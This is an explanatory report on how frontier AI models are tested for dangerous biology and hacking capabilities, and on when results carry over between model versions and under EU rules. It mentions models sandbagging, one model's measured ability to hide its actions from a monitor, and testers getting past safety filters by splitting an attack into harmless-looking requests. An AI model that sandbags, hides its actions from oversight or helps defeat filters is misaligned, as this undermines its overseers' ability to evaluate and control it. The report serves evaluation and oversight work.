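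When only models flagged by a light test get a fuller one, as in AISI's scheme, a dangerous model that the light test misses never gets the fuller test. If the light test flags 80% of dangerous models and the fuller test detects 90% of those, the two together catch 72%. Even a perfect fuller test would raise this only to 80%. Lowering the score at which the light test flags a model, so that it catches 95% of dangerous ones, would raise the total from 72% to about 86%, but more harmless models would also go through expensive testing. The Frontier Model Forum accepts this trade-off because missing a harmful capability is worse than running an unnecessary test. It also notes that small gains on a benchmark matter less when a model is far from the threshold, because even a large measurement error would not put it close. A light test can most safely replace the fuller one for these models.

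### When models reach the proxy's ceiling

An easier test can help rule out a risk only while some models still do badly on it. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR. Before models reached that level, a developer could cite scores below the experts' as evidence against a risk. Once a model beats the experts, the developer can no longer make that argument, but the score doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

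Comparisons between models also become unreliable when scores approach the maximum. If one model scores 98% and its successor 99%, the successor could be slightly better or far better. AISI had this problem with its separate hacking tasks. Even on a tight token budget, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI could not tell how quickly either model's reliability would fall on longer tasks. Harder questions make differences measurable again for a while, but METR notes that models seem to beat most benchmarks within months.

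When an easier task can no longer show that a model is below the threshold, the developer can run a fuller test or act as if the model had crossed it. Anthropic did the latter in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards to prevent it from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled out the need for these safeguards in earlier models. It could not do so for Claude Opus 4, though it had not established that the model needed them.

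Reports of such decisions can overstate the evidence. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had delayed Astra after the model "reached critical hacking abilities" in testing, but OpenAI said at the time that it could not rule out such abilities. A developer that takes a precaution like this lacks evidence that the model is safe, but it does not necessarily have evidence that the model is dangerous.

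The METR post argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. Recent filters for weapons-related requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so a company that waited for proof might have to delay a release or release the model without filters.

### Biology: answering questions and working in a laboratory

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biosecurity-relevant tasks that need only a computer. Novices with access to language models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using the internet had scores on four of the sets, and the novices with models beat the experts on three.

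*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in a real laboratory. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience and worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

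The main outcome was success on three tasks that represent the core steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to grow human cells, assemble DNA, and produce a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes. They were given goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Four of the 77 participants with AI models completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

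#### How much the trial can show

The ratio between those success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with the models cutting novices' success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The interval is wide because only nine people finished. The researchers had planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

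The trial is more informative about the success rate itself. Four of the 77 people succeeded, which gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 11.5% on that rate. This is good evidence that most such novices could not finish these tasks in eight weeks with mid-2025 models. It doesn't settle whether the models raised the success rate from, say, 4% to 8%, which could matter if many people tried.

Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. Among people with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions (79.7% against 62.5%). The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled the tasks in one statistical analysis and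 estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That analysis makes better use of the data, but the researchers had not planned it, and its interval includes the possibility of no benefit.

#### Why the scores and the trial disagree

One explanation is that the questions leave out what makes laboratory work hard for a novice. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, mistakes that an expert would probably recognise but a novice may not. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching.

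Another possible explanation is that the novices didn't use the models as well as they could have. Two in five never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped with troubleshooting. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using the same kind of help, so the users sometimes limited the results. But in the laboratory trial, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues can't tell how much each explanation contributes.

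The trial is also a stand-in for a real attack. It supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA task, and never required participants to combine the tasks into one project. These features make success easier than it would be for a real attacker, while the eight-week limit and the ban on studying at home make it harder.

Neither kind of result establishes how much risk current models pose. Participants started with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only about two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Testers can put the same questions to every new model, but high scores on such questions had already not translated into a clear advantage in the laboratory. In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said in a press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security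 Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of their reach. The trial gives that claim some support for growing cells, but not for the whole sequence of tasks.

#### Can experts judge the link?

Developers rely on experts to say which proxies matter, so it helps to know how well experts predicted the trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to forecast the trial's results.

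| Group | Median forecast with models | Median forecast with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Virology experts | 40% | 30% |
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| All 77 respondents | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists did worst, although the groups are small and the differences between them are uncertain. More than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells, which experts had also expected to be hard for beginners because it depends on skills that people usually learn from a mentor. Anyone who based a bottleneck assessment on that step would have assumed a barrier that most novices could already get past without AI.

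Linking the trial to an actual disaster is still a matter of judgement. The median respondent gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage, and lowered it to 0.2% after seeing the results. If a repeat trial found 25% success with models and 5% without, respondents would put the risk at 0.7%. They therefore think a fivefold effect in the laboratory would roughly double the risk from their original 0.3%. Parry and colleagues measured opinions, which no experiment can check directly.

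The METR post proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year to check what benchmark scores mean, and using benchmarks for the models released in between. One leading set of biology questions cost an estimated $2.9 million, more than the trial, so money is less of an obstacle than finding people who can run such trials well. The plan works only where a company can tighten safeguards after release if a trial gives worrying results. It would not work for a model whose weights are public, or where a few months of extra risk would be intolerable.

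### Cyber: what simulated networks leave out

Evaluators can test hacking more realistically than biology, because they can build a network and let a model attack it. They began with capture-the-flag exercises. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that these lack realism and complexity and poorly represent the monitoring that real defenders use. AISI therefore started building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with several connected machines.

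A high score on separate tasks, the easier proxy, did not guarantee reliable success on a range. GPT-5.5 was nearly perfect on AISI's longest separate tasks but completed the range "The Last Ones", a 32-step network attack, in only three of ten attempts.

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes AISI as saying that "The Last Ones" had no active defenders or defensive tools and did not penalize a model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that it "cannot say for sure" whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

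#### A harder range

AISI then spent five months building a range called Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Zero Energy has stronger protections than "The Last Ones", including automated ones on its machines, and AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it.

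AISI announced on 1 December 2026 that two models had solved its hardened cyber range. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. For GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 successes in 12 runs give a 95% lower bound of about 78% on its success rate, by the same reasoning as for repeated failures. That bound applies only to the network as AISI set it up. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways in which this network differs from a real one.

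| Feature of the test | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| No security staff or AI system responded to the attack | Easier than attacking a company that monitors its network |
| A set of Windows protections, including one for stored passwords, was off | Easier |
| The machines had no security updates from September 2026 or later | Easier than a fully updated network |
| A set-up error let the models reach protected internal services from the start | Easier than breaking in from outside |
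| The network had no cloud login services, real users or outdated systems | Uncertain, since these can be obstacles or weak points |
| The models had no human guidance, and could have had a better harness or larger budget | Harder than for a well-resourced attacker |

OpenAI's safeguards were also off, so the result shows what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

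The test is still useful, but these differences limit what can be concluded from it. The models did find their own way through a hardened network, although no one was defending it. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC says the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Help Net Security reports his view that the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", break into some share of UK company networks on their own. A resemblance test can reasonably support that conclusion, because it concerns the real networks that are most like the simulated one or weaker.

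A model that fails to solve the Zero Energy range, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, may still be able to break into a company with weaker security, so failing doesn't rule out that risk. An easier range would be a better test of it.

#### Adding defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) is an early attempt to measure how much the missing defenders matter, using simulated networks in which AI agents defend against attacks by Claude Opus 4.6. How much the defence helped depended on the network and on the quality of the defenders' actions, not just on their presence. The attackers were less stealthy than their instructions required, so the experiments probably overstate how well defenders would detect a careful attacker.

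*AgentCyberRange* (2026), which covers several simulated networks, gives reasons to expect that good defenders would stop some attacks. Models often missed hidden entry points, set off decoy systems that defenders use as traps, and left warning signs when defences were active. Their results also varied a good deal between runs. A range without defenders can't show that a model is bad at avoiding detection, because noisy attacks succeed there as easily as quiet ones.

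A defended network can still give a misleading comparison between models. The consultancy Booz Allen tested models against one without a harness (supporting software), to measure what each could do alone. Only Claude Mythos reached the end. But according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*, adding an inexpensive harness removed the differences between the models. Attackers can add a harness too, so the original ranking was a poor guide to which models would be dangerous in their hands.

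## When does a test of one model version count for another?

Even a realistic test is direct evidence only about the version that the tester used. Developers often train a model further after the slowest tests have begun, and they keep updating it after release. Nobody can repeat a months-long laboratory trial after each change, so developers usually argue that the earlier result still holds. The argument runs as follows:

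1. The test of version A supports a particular claim about version A.
2. The developer knows how version B differs from version A.
3. None of those differences affects the claim.
4. The claim therefore holds for version B.

Which differences between versions matter depends on the claim. Training that improves how a model formats its answers is unlikely to teach it virology, but it may help a lot on hacking tasks, where a badly formatted command can end the run. A claim that version A can't carry out some attack also holds for version B if B is no better at it, even if the two differ in other ways. The EU code of practice has a rule of this kind for models that are "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed.

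When a test of version A is used to support a claim about version B, any weakness in the test weakens that claim too. If a small token budget hid some of A's ability, the claim about B is no better supported than the claim about A, however similar the two versions are. Small changes can also add up. Suppose each of ten updates adds two points to a model's hacking score, and the developer decides each time that two points don't justify a new test. The final version would then score 20 points higher than the tested one. A developer can avoid this by comparing each update with the last fully tested version instead of the one just before it.

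### Changes that can break the argument

| Change | How the old result can become wrong | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | The model gains an ability or refuses less often | Tasks the old version narrowly failed, and refusals |
| New tools | The model can carry out steps it could previously only describe | Tasks that use the tool |
| Longer context | The model keeps track of longer work | Long tasks that the old version failed |
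| Changed filters or system prompt | Attacks that used to fail may succeed | Attacks on the new configuration |
| Permission to fine-tune | Users can train refusals away or bring out hidden abilities | The model after fine-tuning |

Only further training requires changing the model's weights. The other changes can make an old result wrong even if the weights stay the same.

When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in December 2024, it let software companies add their own standing message to every request from their users. OpenAI (2024) recognised that a company could use this message to get around the safeguards, so it trained o1 to give OpenAI's own instructions priority and wrote new tests of whether it did. When the two sets of instructions conflicted, o1 followed OpenAI's 80% of the time. Tests of the earlier o1-preview could not have measured this, because OpenAI had not let companies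 add such a message to that model.

### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI has published results for two checkpoints of the same model on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack with 32 steps. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the earlier checkpoint finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The newer checkpoint finished it in six of ten.

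Chance alone could easily produce this difference. The two checkpoints together finished nine of 20 attempts. Fisher's exact test gives a probability of about 37% that those nine successes would split at least as unevenly as three and six if the checkpoints were equally capable. The 95% confidence interval for the change in success rate runs from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about 60. AISI would have needed about 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%.

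The two set-ups match as far as AISI describes them, with the same network, ten attempts each and a budget of up to 100 million tokens. AISI does not say what training the model received between the two tests or whether the harness was the same, so a better harness could explain some of the difference.

"Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, provides better evidence of improvement. The earlier checkpoint never completed it because it got stuck in the office network that comes before the industrial equipment. The newer one completed it in three of ten attempts. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, then across both networks it succeeded three times in 20 and the newer one nine times in 20. Two equally capable checkpoints would differ by that much about 7% of the time. Real improvement is the more likely explanation, though the evidence is moderate.

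A claim that Mythos Preview could not complete "Cooling Tower" would have been false for the newer checkpoint. Either the model had gained the ability, or the first test had too few attempts to reveal it. A model that succeeds 15% of the time will fail ten attempts in a row about one time in five. AISI concludes that its estimates can change meaningfully with later versions of the same model, so capability can jump without a change in product name.

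Model names can also make it hard to tell whether two results are for the same version. Digital Today, a Korean news site, reported that GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in two of ten attempts, while AISI later reported three of ten. The Decoder, another news site, labels the model in AISI's later chart GPT-5.5-Cyber, so the two figures may describe different variants. A difference of one success in ten attempts is too small to show whether they do.

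### One model, two sets of safeguards

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model, states that the two have identical weights. Fable 5.1 is for the general public and has extra filters against misuse in areas such as biology and hacking. Mythos 5.1 has looser filters and is only for vetted users.

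Anthropic measured Mythos 5.1's hacking ability with the safeguards off. In one test, the model had to turn known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser into working attacks, and it succeeded in 245 of 250 trials. That result also applies to Fable 5.1 if someone gets past its filters, because they would then be using the same model.

The result does not show what an ordinary Fable user can do. On most interfaces, when Fable's filters flag a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic therefore concluded that Fable 5.1 gives hackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does, and reported no separate hacking scores for Fable 5.1. This conclusion holds only if the filters work, so they had to be tested on Fable itself.

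Outside testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable and sent it more than 6,500 requests. They never got a complete working attack from Fable alone. In four sessions, they split the task into harmless-looking requests and produced an attack with help from a weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable's material. Tests of Mythos 5.1 could not have supported any of these findings, because it does not have the same filters as Fable.

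Even a system prompt can change the result a great deal. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in seven languages, without its production filters. With no system prompt, the model gave a harmful response 5.33% of the time. With nearly the same system prompt as Anthropic's own chat product, it did so 0.47% of the time. A company that builds a product on the model without a system prompt can't rely on the lower figure. Anthropic also couldn't have reused the result from the previous model, Mythos 5, which gave harmful responses only 2.9% of the time without a system prompt.

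Safeguards may affect scores on legitimate work too. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, Anthropic's scores were 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1, according to TechSpot. Sampling error could explain part of the gap. But if the safeguards interrupted some tasks, Fable's score understates what the model it shares with Mythos can do.

#### What Anthropic carried over

The biology tests relied on an argument that two checkpoints were equivalent. The final model refused many of the requests, so Anthropic used an earlier checkpoint with safeguards off for expert testing and for several automated tests about known weapons. It ran the automated tests about novel weapons on the final model. A summary in the card states that all the evaluations used the final model, but the detailed account a few pages later shows that some did not.

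Testing a safeguards-off checkpoint in place of the final model may have made the model look less dangerous. Experts found that the checkpoint gave overconfident plans and made errors that only a specialist would catch. Anthropic cited weaknesses of this kind when it concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon. But it also suspected that the weaknesses were somewhat worse in the checkpoint than in the final model. It said that similar weaknesses were easy to observe in the final model, and that the mismatch modestly lowered its confidence. This is reasonable, but a published comparison of the two versions on questions that neither refuses would have been more convincing.

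Anthropic also reused parts of its assessments of earlier models. It skipped a set of automated AI research tasks because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on them. For the risk that a model secretly works against its developers, it kept the main argument from its August 2026 risk report but retested one premise by measuring whether the new model could hide its actions. On one test, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 1.6 to 2.1 times as often as Mythos Preview. Anthropic judged that the argument still held, partly because it now used a stronger model to monitor for hidden actions. It was right to retest the premise, since further training could easily have made it false.

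Safeguards need a new test whenever the developer changes them, but that test can't always be completed. With GPT-5.5, a configuration problem kept AISI from checking OpenAI's repaired cyber safeguards, according to The Decoder and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

### The dispute over o1's system card

System cards did not always make clear which version the developer had tested. The original o1 card, which OpenAI (2024) published on 5 December, warned only that the deployed model's performance "may vary slightly" from the reported figures. Readers soon noticed that o1 did worse than the older o1-preview on some tests. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained that OpenAI had run those tests on an earlier checkpoint, which was worse at following instructions.

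In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that a card meant to show that a model was safe to release largely described a weaker one. Roon had argued that the tests were meant to certify that models were not dangerous, rather than to show off their abilities. But a weaker checkpoint is especially unsuitable for that purpose, because the stronger model may succeed at dangerous tasks that the weaker one failed. Mowshowitz asked OpenAI on 11 December which results applied to the released model, and two days later he had received no substantive answer.

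On 19 December, OpenAI added a section to the card naming the two checkpoints that had been tested. OpenAI had tested refusals and resistance to known attacks on the version released on 5 December. Outside testers had used a "near-final" checkpoint, as had OpenAI in its own tests for dangerous capabilities. Mowshowitz was therefore right that the tests most important to his argument were run on an older version, but wrong to assume the same of the refusal tests.

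OpenAI argued that the earlier results still applied because the later training had only improved how o1 followed instructions and formats. The card gives no comparison of the two checkpoints to support this, and one passage in it gives a reason for doubt. In that passage, which Mowshowitz quotes, METR estimated that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, for instance because the model used its tools incorrectly. Better instruction-following could turn some of those failures into successes even if the model had learned nothing new about the tasks.

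The correction was also out of date when it appeared. OpenAI had launched an improved o1 on 17 December, and according to a footnote, the card does not cover it.

OpenAI was clearer with its next reasoning model. The *o3-mini system card* listed a near-final checkpoint and the launched one, and stated which results came from each. OpenAI carried over its conclusions from adversarial testing and two persuasion tests with human participants from the near-final checkpoint to the launched one, and ran every other test on the launched one. This division is sensible because tests with people are the slowest to repeat, but the argument for carrying over their results still relied on a description of the training.

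Labels can still name the wrong model. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 two days after publishing it, because figures in three places had named Mythos instead of Fable.

### What a sample rerun can detect

A developer can support an equivalence argument by running the same sample of tasks on both versions, which takes less work than repeating the full evaluation. It should rerun the old version rather than rely on its old score, because the test itself may have changed. When Anthropic updated the software for a set of virology questions, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, although neither model had changed.

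Testing both versions on the same tasks also makes the comparison more precise. Some tasks are harder than others, and comparing the results task by task removes much of the variation this causes. For tasks that a model either passes or fails, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks where the two versions got different results.

Suppose each version tries *n* tasks once, and the results differ on a share *f* of them. The smallest change in the overall score that the comparison has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

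*d* = 2.8 × √(*f*/*n*).

If the two versions get different results on 20 of 100 tasks, *d* is about 12.5 points, and a smaller real improvement would often go unnoticed. To detect a change of 5 points, the developer would need about 630 tasks. If the developer ignored the pairing and compared two average scores near 50%, the smallest detectable change with 100 tasks would be about 20 points.

Now suppose the new version solves 14 of those 20 tasks and the old version solves only the other six, so the new version scores 8 points higher. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 12% of the time, so the developer could truthfully report no statistically significant difference. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 17. If a rise of 10 points would bring the model to a capability threshold, the developer has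 not shown with this sample that the old conclusion still holds. Even if each version had solved ten of the 20 tasks, the interval would extend to a rise of about 9 points.

A developer who wants to claim equivalence should therefore decide beforehand how large a change would matter, then check that the whole interval lies below that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets such limits in advance. It also compares two samples from the same model to measure how much results vary when nothing has changed. If those samples differ on 20 tasks in 100, the 20 differences in the example are not evidence of a change. A comparison with a clearly weaker model checks whether the test can detect a real difference. If it finds none, the sample is too small or too easy.

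Running each task several times also makes smaller differences detectable. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), taking ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that combining pairing with averaging can detect differences several times smaller than a simple comparison can.

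Rerunning many different tests creates the opposite problem, false alarms. If a developer compares two identical versions on 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one shows a significant change. *evalci* (2026) describes comparison software that corrects for this. In one public ranking, the paper found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after the correction.

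A test with a large sample can still miss a dangerous change if it measures the wrong thing. Anthropic tested models on about 830 entry points into open-source programs, asking them to find a flaw and then exploit it. Opus 5 found a flaw in 79.4% of trials and Mythos 5.1 in 78.7%, but Opus 5 took full control of the program on only four targets, compared with 17 for Mythos 5.1. The result for one model is therefore a good guide to how often the other finds flaws, but to support a claim about building attacks, the developer would have to compare how far each attack got.

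## What do laws, codes and company policies require to be repeated?

Most existing rules on retesting require a developer to test again after a specified event, such as the addition of a tool, or a specified period, such as six months. These rules do little about a test that was weak from the start. If a developer finished a three-day test with a crude harness last week and hasn't changed the model since, they don't require a new test. Only a rule about the quality of tests could stop the developer from relying on the result.

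### The legal standing of the EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most advanced general-purpose models with state-of-the-art methods and to reduce systemic risks, which are roughly risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training used more than 10^25 floating point operations (basic arithmetic steps). In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that describes one way to comply. Independent experts led the drafting of its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*).

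Signing the Code is voluntary. Samwald and colleagues state that following it is not conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the Act. A company that doesn't sign still has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them.

Those duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can evaluate a model when the company's information is not enough to judge compliance. A company with too little evidence may therefore face an official evaluation even if nothing in the Code required it to repeat its own.

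### Light tests and full assessments

The *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, distinguishes lighter tests from a full risk assessment. Providers, the companies that put models on the EU market, run the lighter tests throughout a model's life. They choose when to test and justify the choice in advance. They might test after a set amount of training, a new stage of development or a change in who can use the model. These tests are often automated and don't have to meet the Code's quality standards.

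Providers must carry out the full assessment before release. They identify the systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they add safeguards and assess the model again. Between releases, a light test can show that no deeper work is needed, but it can't replace the full assessment before release.

The Code requires providers to consider serious incidents and to monitor models after release. Either can lead to a fuller assessment even when the results of every light test were reassuring, which partly makes up for the usual weakness of staged screening.

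Providers don't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate". This avoids a lot of unnecessary work, but the provider is the first to judge what is still appropriate, so a weak result could be reused in several assessments. The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. Under that definition, an old hacking test with a small token budget would be hard to defend once evaluators had shown that larger budgets reveal much more capability.

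#### When a less advanced method is enough

The Code most clearly allows partial evaluation in its recitals, the introductory statements that guide how to read the rest. They say providers will often need to use at least state-of-the-art methods, "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out with a less advanced process".

The word "conclusively" makes this a narrow exception. A shortage of time or money doesn't qualify, and neither would a model's failure on a short test if a better harness might have led to success. A simple comparison might be enough if the model scored far below a thoroughly tested older model and had no new kinds of ability. The exception therefore depends on how far the model is from being dangerous and how much the simpler method could have missed.

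### The standard for a full evaluation

Appendix 3 of the Code describes how providers should conduct the evaluations in a full assessment. The table lists its main conditions and how far each allows a weaker test.

| Condition | What the provider must ensure | Room for a weaker test |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Testers at least match the skill of the relevant attackers and the tools that users are likely to have | Less effort may be enough when the relevant attackers are unskilled |
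| Access | Testers have adequate access, including internals, reasoning traces and the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate | Depends on the risk, the method and the danger of a leak |
| Time | Testers can design, debug, run and analyse the evaluation | 20 business days is an example that suits most cases, with no fixed minimum |
| Resources | Testers have enough staff and computing power, including for long runs and reruns | "Adequate" has no set amount |
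| External evaluation | Qualified independent evaluators also test the model | Two exceptions, described below |

The elicitation standard has two parts because attackers and ordinary users may draw different abilities out of a model. Suppose a provider expects criminals to use a custom harness and plans to sell the model with a web browser. A test in a plain chat window would match neither use. Providers must also use state-of-the-art techniques to reduce the risk that the test misses abilities or that the model sandbags. The appendix mentions fine-tuning the model and changing the harness and the computing power available during a run.

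The Code requires providers to give testers enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that artificially lower a model's score. It also lists repeated runs under different conditions, large enough samples and close reading of transcripts as ways to show that a result is sound. A provider could therefore need to run an evaluation several times even if the model never changes.

Charnock and colleagues' three levels of access are more specific than the Code's terms, such as "adequate" and "appropriate". The Code's flexible wording lets a provider keep a narrow test short but makes a weak test harder to challenge. If a provider relied on a three-day external evaluation, the Commission could ask why so much less than 20 business days was enough. The provider might have a good answer if the testers already had suitable tasks and were testing only one narrow claim.

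#### External evaluators and the exceptions

External evaluation is the default for signatories. By contrast, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how AI developers use outside assessors "where appropriate". The Forum sees outside assessment as a way to confirm safety claims or add expertise, while internal teams carry out the main assessments.

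The Code allows a provider to go without external evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. It also allows this if the provider can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. This search period is separate from the 20 business days for testing.

If the provider can't find external evaluators, it can still release the model, but it must take the added uncertainty into account when judging the risk. It must already leave a safety margin for problems such as poor elicitation and improvements after the test. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 50% and the provider normally wants it to stay below 40%. Without external evaluators, the provider might lower the limit to 35%. A model that scored 38% would then need stronger safeguards, although it would have passed with external evaluation.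 The Code doesn't set the size of the margin.

AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for third-party evaluations, covering the evaluators' independence, their access and how openly they can report. The standard comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluation organisations. Evaluators can use it to negotiate better conditions before a test or to explain afterwards why a result deserves less weight. Poor access weakens a result from the start, so the standard serves a different purpose from a retesting schedule, which deals with results going out of date.

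### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The Code's rule for similar models puts the logic of equivalence into a formal test. A provider compares the new model with a safe reference model, one risk at a time. The new model qualifies if it meets all three of these conditions:

- The provider foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- On state-of-the-art but lightweight benchmarks, its general and risk-specific scores are no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error.
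- No known difference in abilities, behaviour or safeguards, or any other evidence, suggests a material increase in risk.

The provider may disregard a minor increase in capability if it doesn't materially increase the risk. If the model qualifies, the provider needs no external evaluators for that risk and doesn't have to give outsiders free access for testing after release. If the model qualifies for every risk the provider has identified, the provider can also skip the six-monthly update of its report. The provider must still do its own evaluation of the model.

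A "negligible" margin of error can require thousands of questions. If two models each answer the same 500 questions and score near 60%, the difference between their scores has a 95% margin of about 6 points when the scores are treated as independent. Reducing that margin to 1 point would take around 18,000 questions, or about 7,700 if the provider compared the answers question by question and the models got different results on one question in five. Providers must also leave a safety margin for measurement error, but a lightweight benchmark may still be too small to support the claim.

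The argument also depends on how well the reference model was tested. That model must normally have gone through the full assessment, but one on the market before the chapter was published can qualify without it. The provider must know enough about the older model and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Some of these older models may have had only brief tests, and the weaknesses of those tests could carry over to the comparison.

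If a reference model later loses its status as safe, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. The provider could therefore have to run new tests on a model that hasn't changed. Six months is also a long time to keep offering a model whose safety argument has lost its basis, although the provider's other duties to reduce risk still apply.

### When an old assessment no longer holds

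Providers explain why a model's risks are acceptable in a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's body for overseeing these models. The Code requires an update when a provider has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification. It gives five examples:

- A condition that the provider said would invalidate its argument has come about.
- The model has changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power during use.
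- People are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or near miss.
- New developments suggest that the earlier evaluations are no longer a good guide, or that the assessment was materially inaccurate.

An update generally requires a new full assessment, although the provider can keep any parts that are still appropriate. Even if the weights stay the same, raising a token limit from 10 million to 100 million could be a reason to test again. A provider may also have to make an update after an incident at another company, if the two companies' models have materially similar abilities and behaviour.

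The last example, which includes material improvements in evaluation methods, comes closest to a rule for discarding a completed test. A provider may therefore have to revisit a result that met the best standard of its time. If a provider had argued that its model couldn't carry out network attacks because it failed at 10 million tokens, for instance, AISI's results on "The Last Ones" would be a strong reason to reopen the assessment.

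This example still depends on new information. A provider that discovers a serious fault in its harness after a test could reasonably treat the discovery as a new development. If it knew about the fault when it ran the test, it failed to meet the quality standard, but the Code has no separate rule that cancels the result or sets a deadline for repeating the test.

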